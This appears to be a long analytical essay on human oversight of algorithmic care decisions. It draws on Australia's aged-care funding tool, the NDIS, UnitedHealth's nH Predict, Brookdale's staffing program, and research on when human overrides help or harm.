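An assessor interviews the older person and enters answers about her physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs. Some of the data comes from an earlier screening. One algorithm uses the answers to assign one of eight funding levels. A separate algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long she waits for the money. An official called an assessment delegate reviews the case last. The assessor still helps write the support plan and approves certain services, but only within the limits the software has set.

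Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* puts the lowest funding level at A$10,731 a year and the highest at A$78,106. An error of one level costs or gains a person between about A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. An error in the priority category can matter as much. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* reports that the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease complained that she faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite considerable needs. Her case does not show how often this happens, but it shows why a correct funding level is of little use to someone whose condition will change before the money arrives.

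There are reasons to expect errors. According to Hindustan Times, the best way to build such a tool is to assess many people, find out what care they need, and then check whether the care they received had good results. No public evidence suggests that anyone did this. Instead, experts estimated from the answers how much support a person would need. The assessment also combines 11 separate validated tools, each with its own error rate. If, for example, each were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57% of people. Many of these errors would be too small to change the funding level, and some would cancel out, so the rate of wrong funding levels could be much lower, but nobody can calculate it without a study of outcomes.

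Assessors often know things that the questions do not cover, and they can type these into free-text boxes. But The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard this text was left out of the final assessment. An assessor might write that the applicant's husband, who lifts her into the shower every morning, is about to have a hip operation. If no scored question captures this, the result will be the same as if he were fit.

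The May 2025 guide for the assessment workforce allowed assessors to accept or adjust the tool's results (HelloCare, 2025). The government removed that power before Support at Home began in November 2025, against expert advice. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm. Davy found that a few predefined exceptions remained. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, later said that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions.

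The Older Persons Advocacy Network then recorded a 50% rise in requests for information and advocacy over three months. About 800 people had asked for a review by the time Hindustan Times published its article, and Liao's count for mid-2026 was 989. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers benefit financially from higher funding levels, and neither a collection of bad cases nor the number of review requests can establish an error rate. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in the 2024–25 financial year, so if the pace stayed similar, fewer than one person in a hundred asked for a review. That could mean that most results were right, or that most people did not know how to object.

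The department could have learned more from its own staff, but its representatives could not tell the Senate inquiry how many times delegates had challenged the algorithm's outcome. A care home can easily avoid this gap by recording every request to change a result, including those the rules do not allow, because the refused requests are the only evidence of what overseers would have changed if the rules had let them.

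### Correcting the answers or escalating the case

Under pressure, the government introduced a partial remedy by allowing delegates to send a completed assessment back to the assessor if they find an error in it. This helps if the assessor recorded, for example, that a man can dress himself when he cannot, but not if all the answers are correct and his funding level is still too low.

An overseer who can change only the inputs is tempted to falsify them when she believes that the result is wrong. She can make the man look slightly more disabled on paper until the level rises. He may get the care he needs, but the next nurse who reads his record could plan his care around a disability he does not have. The people who maintain the rule also lose the evidence that it failed. Letting the overseer change the result openly, and keeping the original beside the new one, avoids both problems.

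On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, opposed only by the governing Labor Party. The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority. It still needed a vote in the House of Representatives. That morning Sam Rae, the aged care minister, promised a different solution. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, describes his plan to let a delegate escalate a case to the System Governor (the head of the health department), who could then use discretion. Rae expected this route to be used only for a few people whose needs the tool measures badly. The government announced the new route on 16 October and expects it to open in January 2027.

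A decision about a funding level has lasting effects and usually leaves some time for a second opinion, so letting delegates escalate cases to someone senior can be reasonable. How well this works depends largely on how many cases the department can decide and on what the older person receives while she waits. If delegates escalated 1% of 200,000 assessments a year, the department would have to decide about eight cases every working day. If it could handle only two, delegates would learn to escalate only the most extreme cases. Escalation would be too slow for the people in the example home's second row, whose care has to change tonight.

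### What the Ombudsman found

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, began investigating in April 2026, and the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review. In July, the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the tool, along with long waits, co-payments and rising prices, among the settings that were "all too often accelerating decline".

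Anderson published his report on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and made ten recommendations. His main recommendation on delegates' authority was that Parliament should let them substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to its narrower escalation process, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Anderson doubted that escalation would be enough.

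He also wrote that the department "may still not" understand key parts of the legal framework it had created (quoted in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*). He called the tool a "technological black box". The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, after Davy complained that the specifications were secret. Anderson welcomed this, but thought it unclear whether outside experts could use the material to reproduce a result. He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the inquiry into robodebt, Australia's failed automated debt-recovery scheme.

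Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong one. His report is strong evidence about how the department designed, explained and supervised the tool, but it does not show whether the tool assigns the right funding to most people. The department defends the tool by citing 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and the 200,000 assessments mentioned above, which it says informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

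A Senate committee reached a similar conclusion about authority in its interim report of November 2026. It called for an immediate change in the law to let clinicians intervene at the point of assessment, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The government has announced an independent review of both algorithms, which is the first real chance to find out how accurate the tool is, and expects to publish the results in the first half of 2027.

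### The disability scheme's second assessment

Australia has designed a similar arrangement for its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for disabled people. Under amendments that Parliament passed in 2024, an assessor reports on a person's needs and a set method turns that report into a budget. The delegate, the official who signs the plan, may accept the assessment or order a new one, but may not amend the budget. Guardian Australia reported in December 2025 that the tribunal which hears appeals could send a person back for another assessment, but could not raise or restore the funding itself.

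The agency that runs the scheme had planned to start using these budgets in mid-2026. In 2026, Davy described the scheme as still moving towards computer-guided planning and noted that many people worry about "robo-planning". The minister sets the budget method in separate rules, so details could change before the budgets affect participants.

A new assessment is a good remedy if the first assessor was careless or met the person on an unusually good day. But if the method undervalues a need, a second accurate assessment will produce the same low budget as the first. The delegate may then order a third or give up. Reassessment also takes time. In aged care, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and the average wait was 53.5 days, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. A disabled person sent through the process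 twice could spend months on a budget that everyone involved believes is wrong.

### The case for consistency

The department had a serious reason for removing the override. It argues that aged-care funding is limited and that standardisation is a way to share it out consistently and equitably. Two people with the same needs should get the same help, whether they live in Perth or a small country town, and whether or not a confident relative comes to the interview. If assessors can raise a result, families have a reason to press them, and those who press hardest are not necessarily those in greatest need. Removing that power also protects assessors from pleading and bullying. And if one assessor raises half the results she sees and another almost none, a person's care depends on which assessor they get.

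When money is short, mistakenly increasing one person's help leaves less for others. More than 106,000 Australians were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026, and figures from earlier in the year showed that over 6,400 had died in the queue. A formula can treat the person being assessed and those waiting alike, whereas an assessor wants to help the person in front of her and does not see the stranger who will wait another month as a result.

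Consistency also makes mistakes easier to repair. When a fixed rule gives too little weight to dementia, it does so for everyone, and one correction helps everyone. If assessors fix the problem case by case, only the applicants with alert assessors get the right funding, and the faulty rule may stay in place for years because the worst complaints have gone away.

The Senate's bill adds to the concern about cost because it would let assessors correct results that are too low but not those that are too high. Rae claimed that it would cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and lengthen waits to around five months, claims that Egan calls unsubstantiated. If the A$6 billion covers four years and is all extra funding for the roughly 390,000 people who had packages in June 2026, a rough calculation suggests that between about a fifth and three-quarters of them would have to move up a level. This is hard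 to reconcile with Rae's view that the tool fails only a small number of people, unless he expected assessors to raise many results that were already right. HeadTopics also reports an MP's claim that the government underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, which would weaken the argument that each increase must come out of someone else's care. The minister blamed the underspending on providers' limited capacity, and if he is right, extra funding alone would not produce more carers.

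A formula gives the same result for the same answers, but this doesn't ensure that people with equal needs get equal help. If one woman's husband is about to have an operation and another's is fit, giving them identical scores treats them unequally. The answers also depend on the assessor. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, summarising the Guardian's coverage, reports that the department did not verify whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, or enforce the quality checks in its contracts. If two assessors would score the same man differently, the formula will carry that inconsistency into his funding.

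The case for consistency is strongest where the questions capture most of what matters, assessors answer them reliably and outsiders can check the rule. The Australian system does not clearly meet any of these conditions. But this alone doesn't prove that an override would help, because people might use it badly.

### Whether overrides make decisions better

The most encouraging evidence comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there who take calls about possible child abuse see a risk score from a model that learned from past cases, then decide whether to send an investigator. For a time, errors in the data produced wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what those scores should have been and compared them with what the staff did. The staff were less likely to follow the tool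 when the score on the screen was wrong, even in cases where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

Unlike many overseers, the staff could judge the risk without the score, because they had heard the call and could look through the family's records. The fault also resembles a typing mistake more than a flaw in how the model assesses risk. The result shows that people with their own information can catch bad inputs, but it is weaker evidence that they would catch a model that misjudges a whole group of families from accurate data.

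Evidence from US bail courts, however, suggests that the power to override an algorithm can make decisions worse. Judges there receive an algorithm's recommendation about whether to release a defendant before trial, and may override it. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed court, so Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed statistical methods to measure the judges' success. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to dramatic events.

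Research on hiring has found something similar. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied companies that used a job test for low-skilled service workers. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation ended up with workers who left sooner. Overrides can also be unfair, as defenders of consistency fear. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to depart from a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

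Later work makes it harder to conclude that algorithms should have the last word. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) returned to Allegheny County. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation. Staff decisions reduced the gap to 9 points, but their effect on accuracy was less clear. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) used a randomised trial in which judges saw a pretrial risk score in some cases but not others. Seeing the score did not make the judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judges with the score would have made those decisions less accurate.

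The two bail studies conflict less than they seem to, because they differed in location, tool and method. Angelova and colleagues looked at cases where judges departed from a recommendation, while Ben-Michael and colleagues compared a judge's decisions as a whole with the algorithm's. Together with the child welfare studies, they suggest that the value of an override depends heavily on who makes it and what that person knows. A nurse who has seen a red heel has relevant information that the motion sensor lacks, while a manager two floors away who feels that the software is too cautious probably has none.

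None of these studies took place in a care home, and the outcomes they measured, such as missed court dates, are much easier to count than whether a resident got enough help with washing. The arithmetic is easier to apply to care homes. If staff in the example home correct two of the four wrong recommendations each day, they cancel the gain if they also change two of the 196 correct ones, about 1%, to wrong ones. But some errors matter more than others. Two unnecessary night checks take perhaps ten minutes, and preventing one fall is worth far more than that. Letting staff add care is therefore easier to defend than letting them remove it, at least while the home has enough staff to provide it.

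A home can also ask the overseer to record the fact behind a change. A note such as "red patch on left heel, seen 7 a.m." takes a few seconds to write. The manager can later see which changes were based on information the software did not have and which on a general dislike of the software. In urgent cases, the overseer should act first and write the note afterwards.

There is no direct evidence on whether assessors would override the Australian tool well, because the law has not let them. The government could find out without changing anybody's funding. Assessors would record the level they would have chosen for a few thousand applicants, and why. Independent clinicians who had not seen either result would assess the same people. If the assessors' changes brought results closer to the clinicians' view, Parliament would have a good reason to restore the override. If the changes mostly added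 money for people with persistent relatives, the department's argument would look much stronger. The independent review due in 2027 could include this test.

### Who takes the blame

An overseer who cannot change the result may still be useful to the organisation as someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a complex automated system, the nearest human may take the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

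One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, and the reactor was losing cooling water. A light in the control room led the operators to believe that the valve was closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators. They did make mistakes, but they were relying on instruments that misled them about the crucial fact that the valve was open.

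An Australian assessor is in a similar position when she tells a woman with a failing memory how much help the woman will get. The assessor is the only person the woman has met in the process, so the woman will naturally hold her responsible. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, argued that the government could not assure people that a qualified human was in control when that human could not override the result.

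The same can happen in a care home. The duty manager asks for three carers, the system removes the third, and she signs the rota with two. A resident falls at 3 a.m. The investigator finds her signature and a policy that makes managers responsible for safe staffing. On Sterz and colleagues' account, the manager is not to blame, but the investigator may never learn that she asked for a third carer. To protect her, the home has to record what she requested, that the system reversed it, and who set the budget limit.

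Adding an override does not always solve this. Suppose the home gives its night nurse full authority over all 200 recommendations but no extra time to check them. In theory she can now prevent every error, but she would need ten hours a day to look for them, so most of the errors will get through. The company can then cite her authority as proof that she was at fault. A home that gives someone the power to change a result therefore has to limit their responsibility to the recommendations they have time to check, and put in writing who answers for the rest.

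## Removing the targets and training that teach staff to accept the output

A nurse may have written authority to change a result and still learn not to use it, because she sees what happens to colleagues who do. Suppose the night nurse in the example home thinks the software is wrong to cut a resident's checks. She can accept the cut with one tap. To reject it, she has to fill in a form, ring the on-call manager and explain herself at her next appraisal. If she accepts and the resident falls, perhaps one time in 20 somebody will connect the fall with her tap. So even when she is certain the software is wrong, accepting the cut is much less likely to cause her trouble than rejecting it.

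Disciplining staff for mistaken overrides gives them more reason to accept the output. In *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (2023), Bannon of the Wall Street Journal describes a cancer nurse in California who received an alert that a patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The nurse thought the patient's leukaemia explained the readings. She could override the alert with a doctor's approval, but risked discipline if she was wrong. She followed the alert and drew blood, and the patient did not have sepsis. The hospital had a reason for its rule, since untreated sepsis can kill quickly and a blood test does little harm. But if a home punishes only mistaken overrides, staff will learn to accept all kinds of recommendations, including those that reduce care.

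Extra paperwork for rejecting a recommendation has a similar effect, which a home can remove by asking for the same effort to accept one. The nurse could write one line for each of the 20 dangerous recommendations a day, whether she accepts or rejects it. At 20 seconds a line, this takes less than seven minutes a day across the whole home.

### A forecast that became a target

The most detailed account of pressure on overseers concerns naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict. In 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a US health news outlet, obtained internal documents and interviewed former employees. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* reproduces their articles.

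A naviHealth care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, enters a patient's diagnosis and other illnesses into the tool. She also answers questions such as how much trouble he has eating with a spoon and how much help he needs to get to the toilet. The tool returns an expected length of stay, a target discharge date and an estimate of the therapy he will need. For a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease, it forecast a stay of 17 days.

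The forecast reflects how long earlier patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies bias in algorithms at the University of California, Berkeley, told STAT that stays also depend on family support, access to the home and ability to pay. A forecast made on arrival also cannot account for an infection the patient catches in the second week. Several former employees still found the tool helpful for understanding what a patient was likely to need, but they objected to how managers used it.

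In 2022, naviHealth set coordinators a target of keeping stays within 3% of the forecast days, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The target applied to all of a coordinator's patients combined, so if the tool allotted ten patients 100 days in total, their stays could total no more than 101.

The 1% target leaves little room for bad luck. One coordinator who spoke to STAT had 27 patients. If the tool allotted each of them 17 days, the total would be 459 days, and a 1% allowance would be about four and a half days. One patient who caught pneumonia and needed another week would exceed that allowance, unless others left early. The 3% target would have allowed nearly 14 days.

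The 2023 target counted "short stays", in which a patient returns to hospital quickly or chooses to recover at home. This made the target easier to meet than it first appears, but it also meant that a coordinator's figures could improve when a patient got worse and went back to hospital on the third day.

Holding staff to a forecast also hides the forecast's mistakes. If coordinators arrange for patients to leave on the predicted day, most stays will match the prediction, and the tool will look accurate even if many people went home too early. If the company later adds those stays to its database, future forecasts will be based partly on them. NaviHealth could not point STAT to any peer-reviewed study that compared its predicted dates with what happened to patients.

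### How coordinators learned

Coordinators who repeatedly tried to extend stays faced questions about whether they needed retraining. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. She had also missed deadlines for filing documents, which she blamed on her caseload. Before that, a manager had questioned her about a 78-year-old man who was not ready to leave on the predicted date. He could not climb the stairs to his home after knee surgery, and the manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down them on his bottom. Lynch herself thought Medicare's rules did not seem to support a longer stay for him.

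Supervisors also tracked how often each coordinator's patients appealed. Lynch recalled being told that her patients appealed too often and that she should ask them why. The company told STAT that it asked such questions to understand unresolved problems, but the tracking still meant that a patient's use of a legal right counted against the coordinator.

Other staff learned that disagreeing achieved nothing. In 2021, coordinators in at least two states complained that naviHealth's physician reviewers had ended payment for patients who still needed antibiotics through a drip, although the coordinators had recorded that these patients were not ready to leave. A supervisor replied that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth said it did not know of these complaints and that it trains physicians to read every document. But if the supervisor was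 right, the physician's review gave these patients little protection, and coordinators had less reason to write careful notes.

UnitedHealth has legitimate reasons to care about how long patients stay. Nursing homes have in the past raised profits by keeping patients longer than necessary, and most people would rather be at home, where the risk of infection is lower. An insurer can pursue these aims without holding staff to a forecast. For example, an independent clinician could review a sample of long and short stays without seeing the tool's predictions. This would identify coordinators who keep patients too long and those who send them home too early.

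### Training that dismisses objections

NaviHealth's training material covered how staff should respond when a nursing home objected. If a nurse said a patient was unsafe to leave, the coordinator was to reply that the forecast came from a "severity-adjusted" comparison with similar patients around the country. A suggested follow-up question was "Why would this patient be any different?" The company said this was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay and was not an absolute rule.

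A "severity-adjusted" prediction may not take the objection into account, because a model can only adjust for facts that somebody has entered. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* describes the case of Judith Sullivan, a 76-year-old recovering from major surgery in Connecticut. She had a wound that needed a new dressing every day and could not climb the stairs to her front door. Neither fact appeared in her nH Predict report or in the notice that ended her coverage. Although a judge later upheld the insurer's decision, her case shows why a nurse may have a good answer to the question in the training document.

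A care home could use almost the same question to teach staff to check. Before accepting a recommendation, a carer would name one thing about the resident that the software does not know and decide whether it matters. The trainer could use real errors from the home's own records, including one that looked convincing. The course should also include cases where a carer wrongly rejected a good recommendation, or it may make staff suspicious of everything.

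### UnitedHealth's defence and the Lokken lawsuit

UnitedHealth has always denied that nH Predict decides coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that a coordinator may approve care but may not refuse it. Only a physician may refuse it, and must do so by applying Medicare's criteria to the individual, without relying on the tool. About 2,000 coordinators and 122 physicians do this work. The memorandum says the tool's forecast helps families and staff prepare for discharge, for instance by ordering safety equipment in time.

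The company also told STAT that the 1% target used company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. It said supervisors would look into the reasons if a coordinator missed the target, but would not apply it to an individual patient's care. The former coordinators remembered it differently, and a 2023 staff presentation showed their monthly performance against the target.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Physicians may make every refusal while the forecast influences which cases reach them and when. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set a patient's review dates, but says they make the final choice of dates using clinical judgement. At each review, the coordinator either approves a longer stay or refers the patient to a physician. A target for length of stay gives coordinators a reason not to approve. The company's statement that only physicians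 refuse care does not address the coordinator's decision.

Some evidence also conflicts with the claim that physicians ignore the forecast. In 2019, a naviHealth physician cited the tool's estimate of 16.6 days when saying that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, no longer qualified for care. The case predates UnitedHealth's purchase of naviHealth, and Walter had a different insurer, so it cannot show how UnitedHealth's physicians worked later.

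The lawsuit by patients' families, Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, may settle the question. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim of the federal court in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith to continue. UnitedHealth's policy documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, but the plaintiffs argue that the company used nH Predict instead.

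In March 2026, a magistrate judge in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records about its staff. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers the evaluation, pay and discipline, since November 2017, of coordinators and physicians who make recommendations about care after hospital. It also covers training, projected savings from the purchase of naviHealth, and the work of UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board. The judge did not require the company to produce the tool's source code or data, which she considered irrelevant to the contract claims. Anyone investigating pressure on overseers could similarly give personnel files priority over code that might explain the tool's forecasts, because the files would show what happened to a coordinator who asked for 20 days when the tool forecast 17.

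The order cites a US Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But UnitedHealth took on naviHealth's staff and procedures along with its software, and the pandemic began within a year, so the increase does not show how much the forecasts contributed. The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate is even weaker because the rate is based only on refusals that patients appealed, as HEALTH CARE un-covered explains.

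By September 2026, no court had ruled on whether the tool made coverage decisions. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for class-action status, with the case expected to be ready for trial around December 2027. These dates may slip because, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026), the magistrate judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer on 1 September and told both sides to propose new deadlines. The amendment adds a defence against the plaintiffs' main theory of loss. Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that customers overpaid for their insurance because the company did not provide the review it had promised. NaviHealth has operated as Home & Community Care since 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in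 AI coverage denial case*.

### Staffing by stopwatch at Brookdale

The US assisted-living chain Brookdale faced similar complaints about a simpler system. Its staffing program, Service Alignment, uses standard times for each task, so it is closer to a fixed-rule algorithm than a learned model. The Washington Post's *Assisted living managers say an algorithm prevented hiring enough staff* (2024) draws on court records, company documents and interviews with more than 35 current and former employees.

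About two decades earlier, executives at another company, Alterra, had timed carers with stopwatches as they made beds, changed soiled briefs and did other tasks. Brookdale acquired the method in a merger and extended it to all its homes between 2013 and 2016. Staff assess residents and list the tasks each one needs done. The program adds up the minutes for everyone in the building and converts the total into a number of employees for each shift.

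Standard times work badly when residents differ. Former managers said that a person with dementia may need two or three times as long as others to shower, because she may refuse to undress in front of a carer she does not remember. At a home near Fort Worth, residents often could not undress, wash and dress again in the 20 minutes the program allowed. If 12 residents with dementia shower on the same day and each takes 50 minutes instead of 20, the staff are six hours short and have to take that time from other residents.

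A total in minutes also doesn't account for where people are. Greg Brown, who managed a home in Denver with four separate buildings, resigned after three months because he thought the program would leave some buildings unattended. If the work in the four buildings adds up to three carers' shifts, the home still needs four carers to have one in each building.

Former employees told the Post that managers who scheduled more staff than the program advised had to propose a plan of correction, and that those who did so repeatedly risked losing part of their annual bonus. Managers who followed the program and ended up with too few carers apparently faced no such requirement. Brookdale called this description inaccurate but did not elaborate.

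An email from Kelly Rubin, who oversaw the system, is harder to dispute because it became part of a court record. She warned regional managers that the program would probably show that some homes needed more staff, but that no home would get more than two additional full-time employees, whatever the program recommended. Rubin later told the Post that she had expected increases because Brookdale staffed its homes more generously than the roughly 500 it had just acquired, and that she wanted managers to adjust the figures to residents' needs. But the email capped increases, and the Post reports that the program forced many homes to cut staff. Anyone judging a staffing system can check for this asymmetry by comparing the company's response when the software recommends more carers with its response when the software recommends fewer.

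Patricia McNeal managed a Brookdale home in Jacksonville, Florida, during the pandemic. She said she repeatedly asked for more staff as residents' health declined. When none came, she scheduled extra workers without approval and recorded them as "training" staff. Brookdale fired her, saying she had not shown "good stewardship to the company's resources". A few weeks later, Louise Walker, whose death an earlier section mentions, fell in the same home. Brookdale denies wrongdoing in Walker's death and calls McNeal's account inaccurate.

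McNeal's workaround also made the home's records misleading. They would have shown a manager who followed the program and did a lot of training. Similarly, an Australian assessor who exaggerates a man's disability makes the funding tool look accurate. Some staff will probably hide their disagreement if their company punishes them for voicing it.

### Brookdale's reply and the lawsuits

Brookdale told Senior Housing News that Service Alignment guides staffing decisions but sets no maximum, and that local managers have "autonomy and discretion" to meet residents' needs. Brookdale also said the allegations came largely from lawyers seeking fees. Argentum, a trade association, accused the Post of relying on isolated events.

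Some of the Post's findings support the company. The program allowed too little time at a home in Chicago where the lifts were too small to take many residents to dinner at once. After the manager complained, Brookdale sent someone to study the problem and restored the earlier staffing level. A federal judge in California also declined to let some claims proceed as a class action, partly because the plaintiffs had not shown that Brookdale staffed its homes in a similar way. If every manager had to follow one formula, staffing might be more uniform, although it would still vary with residents' needs. Interviews with 35 people show that some managers did not have the discretion Brookdale describes, but they cannot establish how often managers at 652 homes felt able to refuse a recommendation.

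In the Tennessee lawsuit, an expert for the plaintiffs examined time sheets from seven Brookdale homes in North Carolina for 2016 to 2022. All seven fell below the state's minimum for care staff in at least 10% of shifts, and four did so in at least a third. Brookdale's expert replied that the analysis left out people such as cooks who helped with care when they had time. When the Post published its article in April 2024, the plaintiffs were still seeking class-action status, and the California case and a suit over Walker's death were due to go to trial later that year.

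A care home that uses staffing software can avoid part of this problem by separating the budget from the software's estimate. The example home could set aside two eight-hour shifts a week that the nurse in charge may use without asking anyone. If she uses both every week, the manager learns that the estimate is probably too low for these residents.

### Interpreting rare overrides

Managers often cite a low override rate as a sign that the software is accurate, while critics cite it as proof that staff defer to it. Two older figures show how low these rates can be. From 2014, Polish job centres used a scored questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that officials changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. Poland abandoned the system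 in 2019. In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to assess whether inmates are likely to reoffend. Saura and Aragó reported in La Vanguardia in 2021 that staff departed from its result in 3.2% of cases.

Neither rate proves that staff defer to the tool. If a tool is wrong once in 170 cases and staff find every error, they will override it once in 170 cases. Staff may also correct a mistake by changing an answer on the questionnaire before the tool produces a result, and a count of overrides would not include that correction. Whether an override rate is too low depends on the tool's error rate, and a later section gives the calculation.

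AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society* (2019) attributed the low override rate in Poland to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the process was objective. These explanations give reason to suspect that staff deferred to the output, but they don't show how many profiles were wrong.

Comparing decisions before and after a rule change can provide stronger evidence. On 8 November 2023, naviHealth told the staff who review requests for rehabilitation that they no longer had to work within "very strict parameters". Until then, they had been unable to approve such care for most people who lived permanently in nursing homes, and had to refer those cases to physicians. The company said an internal review had found that frontline staff could handle more of these cases. If approvals for similar patients rose sharply over the next month, the earlier decisions would have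 reflected the restrictions more than the patients' needs. But naviHealth told STAT that it did not know its denial rates. A care home that removes a target should record overrides before and after the change so that it can make this comparison.

Surveys can reveal when staff disagree with an algorithm but do not override it. In a 2023 survey of 1,042 registered nurses by the union National Nurses United, reported by Bannon, 24% said that an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' interests. Of these nurses, 17% said that they could override the algorithm, 34% that they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% that they were not allowed to. In the union's larger 2024 survey, 69% of nurses whose employers used software to measure the severity of patients' illness said that its results did not match their own assessments.

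The union campaigns for limits on AI in hospitals, and nurses with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. The nurses could also have been wrong about some of their patients. The surveys are most useful as a model for a care home's own anonymous questionnaire, which could ask staff whether they had accepted a recommendation in the last month that they thought was wrong, and what stopped them from changing it.

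### Whether staff obey the machine or the manager

*Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023) reports four experiments, with 1,701 people in total, in which participants consistently followed unethical instructions less when they came from an AI supervisor than from a human one. This bears on whether staff follow software because they see it as an authority in its own right, in which case removing targets would not change much. One reason for the difference seems to be that participants thought the AI had less of a mind. The difference also depended on the participant's age and general tendency to comply without objecting.

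Later experiments found a smaller difference or none. In *Obedience to Robot*, Grzyb, Maj and Dolinski (2023) repeated a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants believe they are giving another person electric shocks. About 90% obeyed to the end, whether the instructions came from a human or a humanoid robot. When Maj and colleagues (2025) gave people a dull computer task, obedience was somewhat lower under a robot, at about 63% compared with 75% under a human. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2024), Leib and colleagues studied advice instead of orders. Advice that encouraged lying increased lying equally whether an AI or a human had written it.

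These studies give little reason to think that people obey a machine more than a human boss, and some reason to think they obey it less. But the studies involved instructions that most people would recognise as wrong, while a recommendation to cut night checks may look harmless. The participants also had no manager who would ask them the next day why they had disobeyed the computer. At naviHealth and Brookdale, according to former staff, managers enforced the software's numbers. A care home should therefore examine what its managers reward before it pays to make the software's screen look less authoritative.

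### Documents that reveal pressure

Much of this pressure leaves a written trace. Someone setting up or inspecting oversight can ask for the documents below.

| Document | What to look for | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Performance targets and bonus rules | A reward for matching the software's output, or for staying within hours it has set | Remove the link, and judge staff on residents' outcomes and on a sample of decisions that a clinician reviews without seeing the output |
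| Appraisals, retraining orders and disciplinary files | Action against people who override, but none against people who accept obvious errors | Protect overrides made in good faith, and have someone outside the line of management approve any discipline that involves one |
| Screens and forms for accepting and overriding | One tap to accept, but a form or a phone call to override | Ask for one line either way on dangerous recommendations, and let staff act first in an emergency |
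| Staffing budgets and emails about exceptions | A limit on increases but none on cuts | Set the budget separately from the software's estimate, and give the nurse in charge a reserve to spend |
| Training slides and scripts | Words such as "objective" or "severity-adjusted", and prepared answers to objections | Teach what the software cannot know, using real errors in both directions |
| Team reports and meeting notes | Rankings of staff by overrides, appeals or extra days of care | Report overrides by type of recommendation, and use them to find faults in the software |
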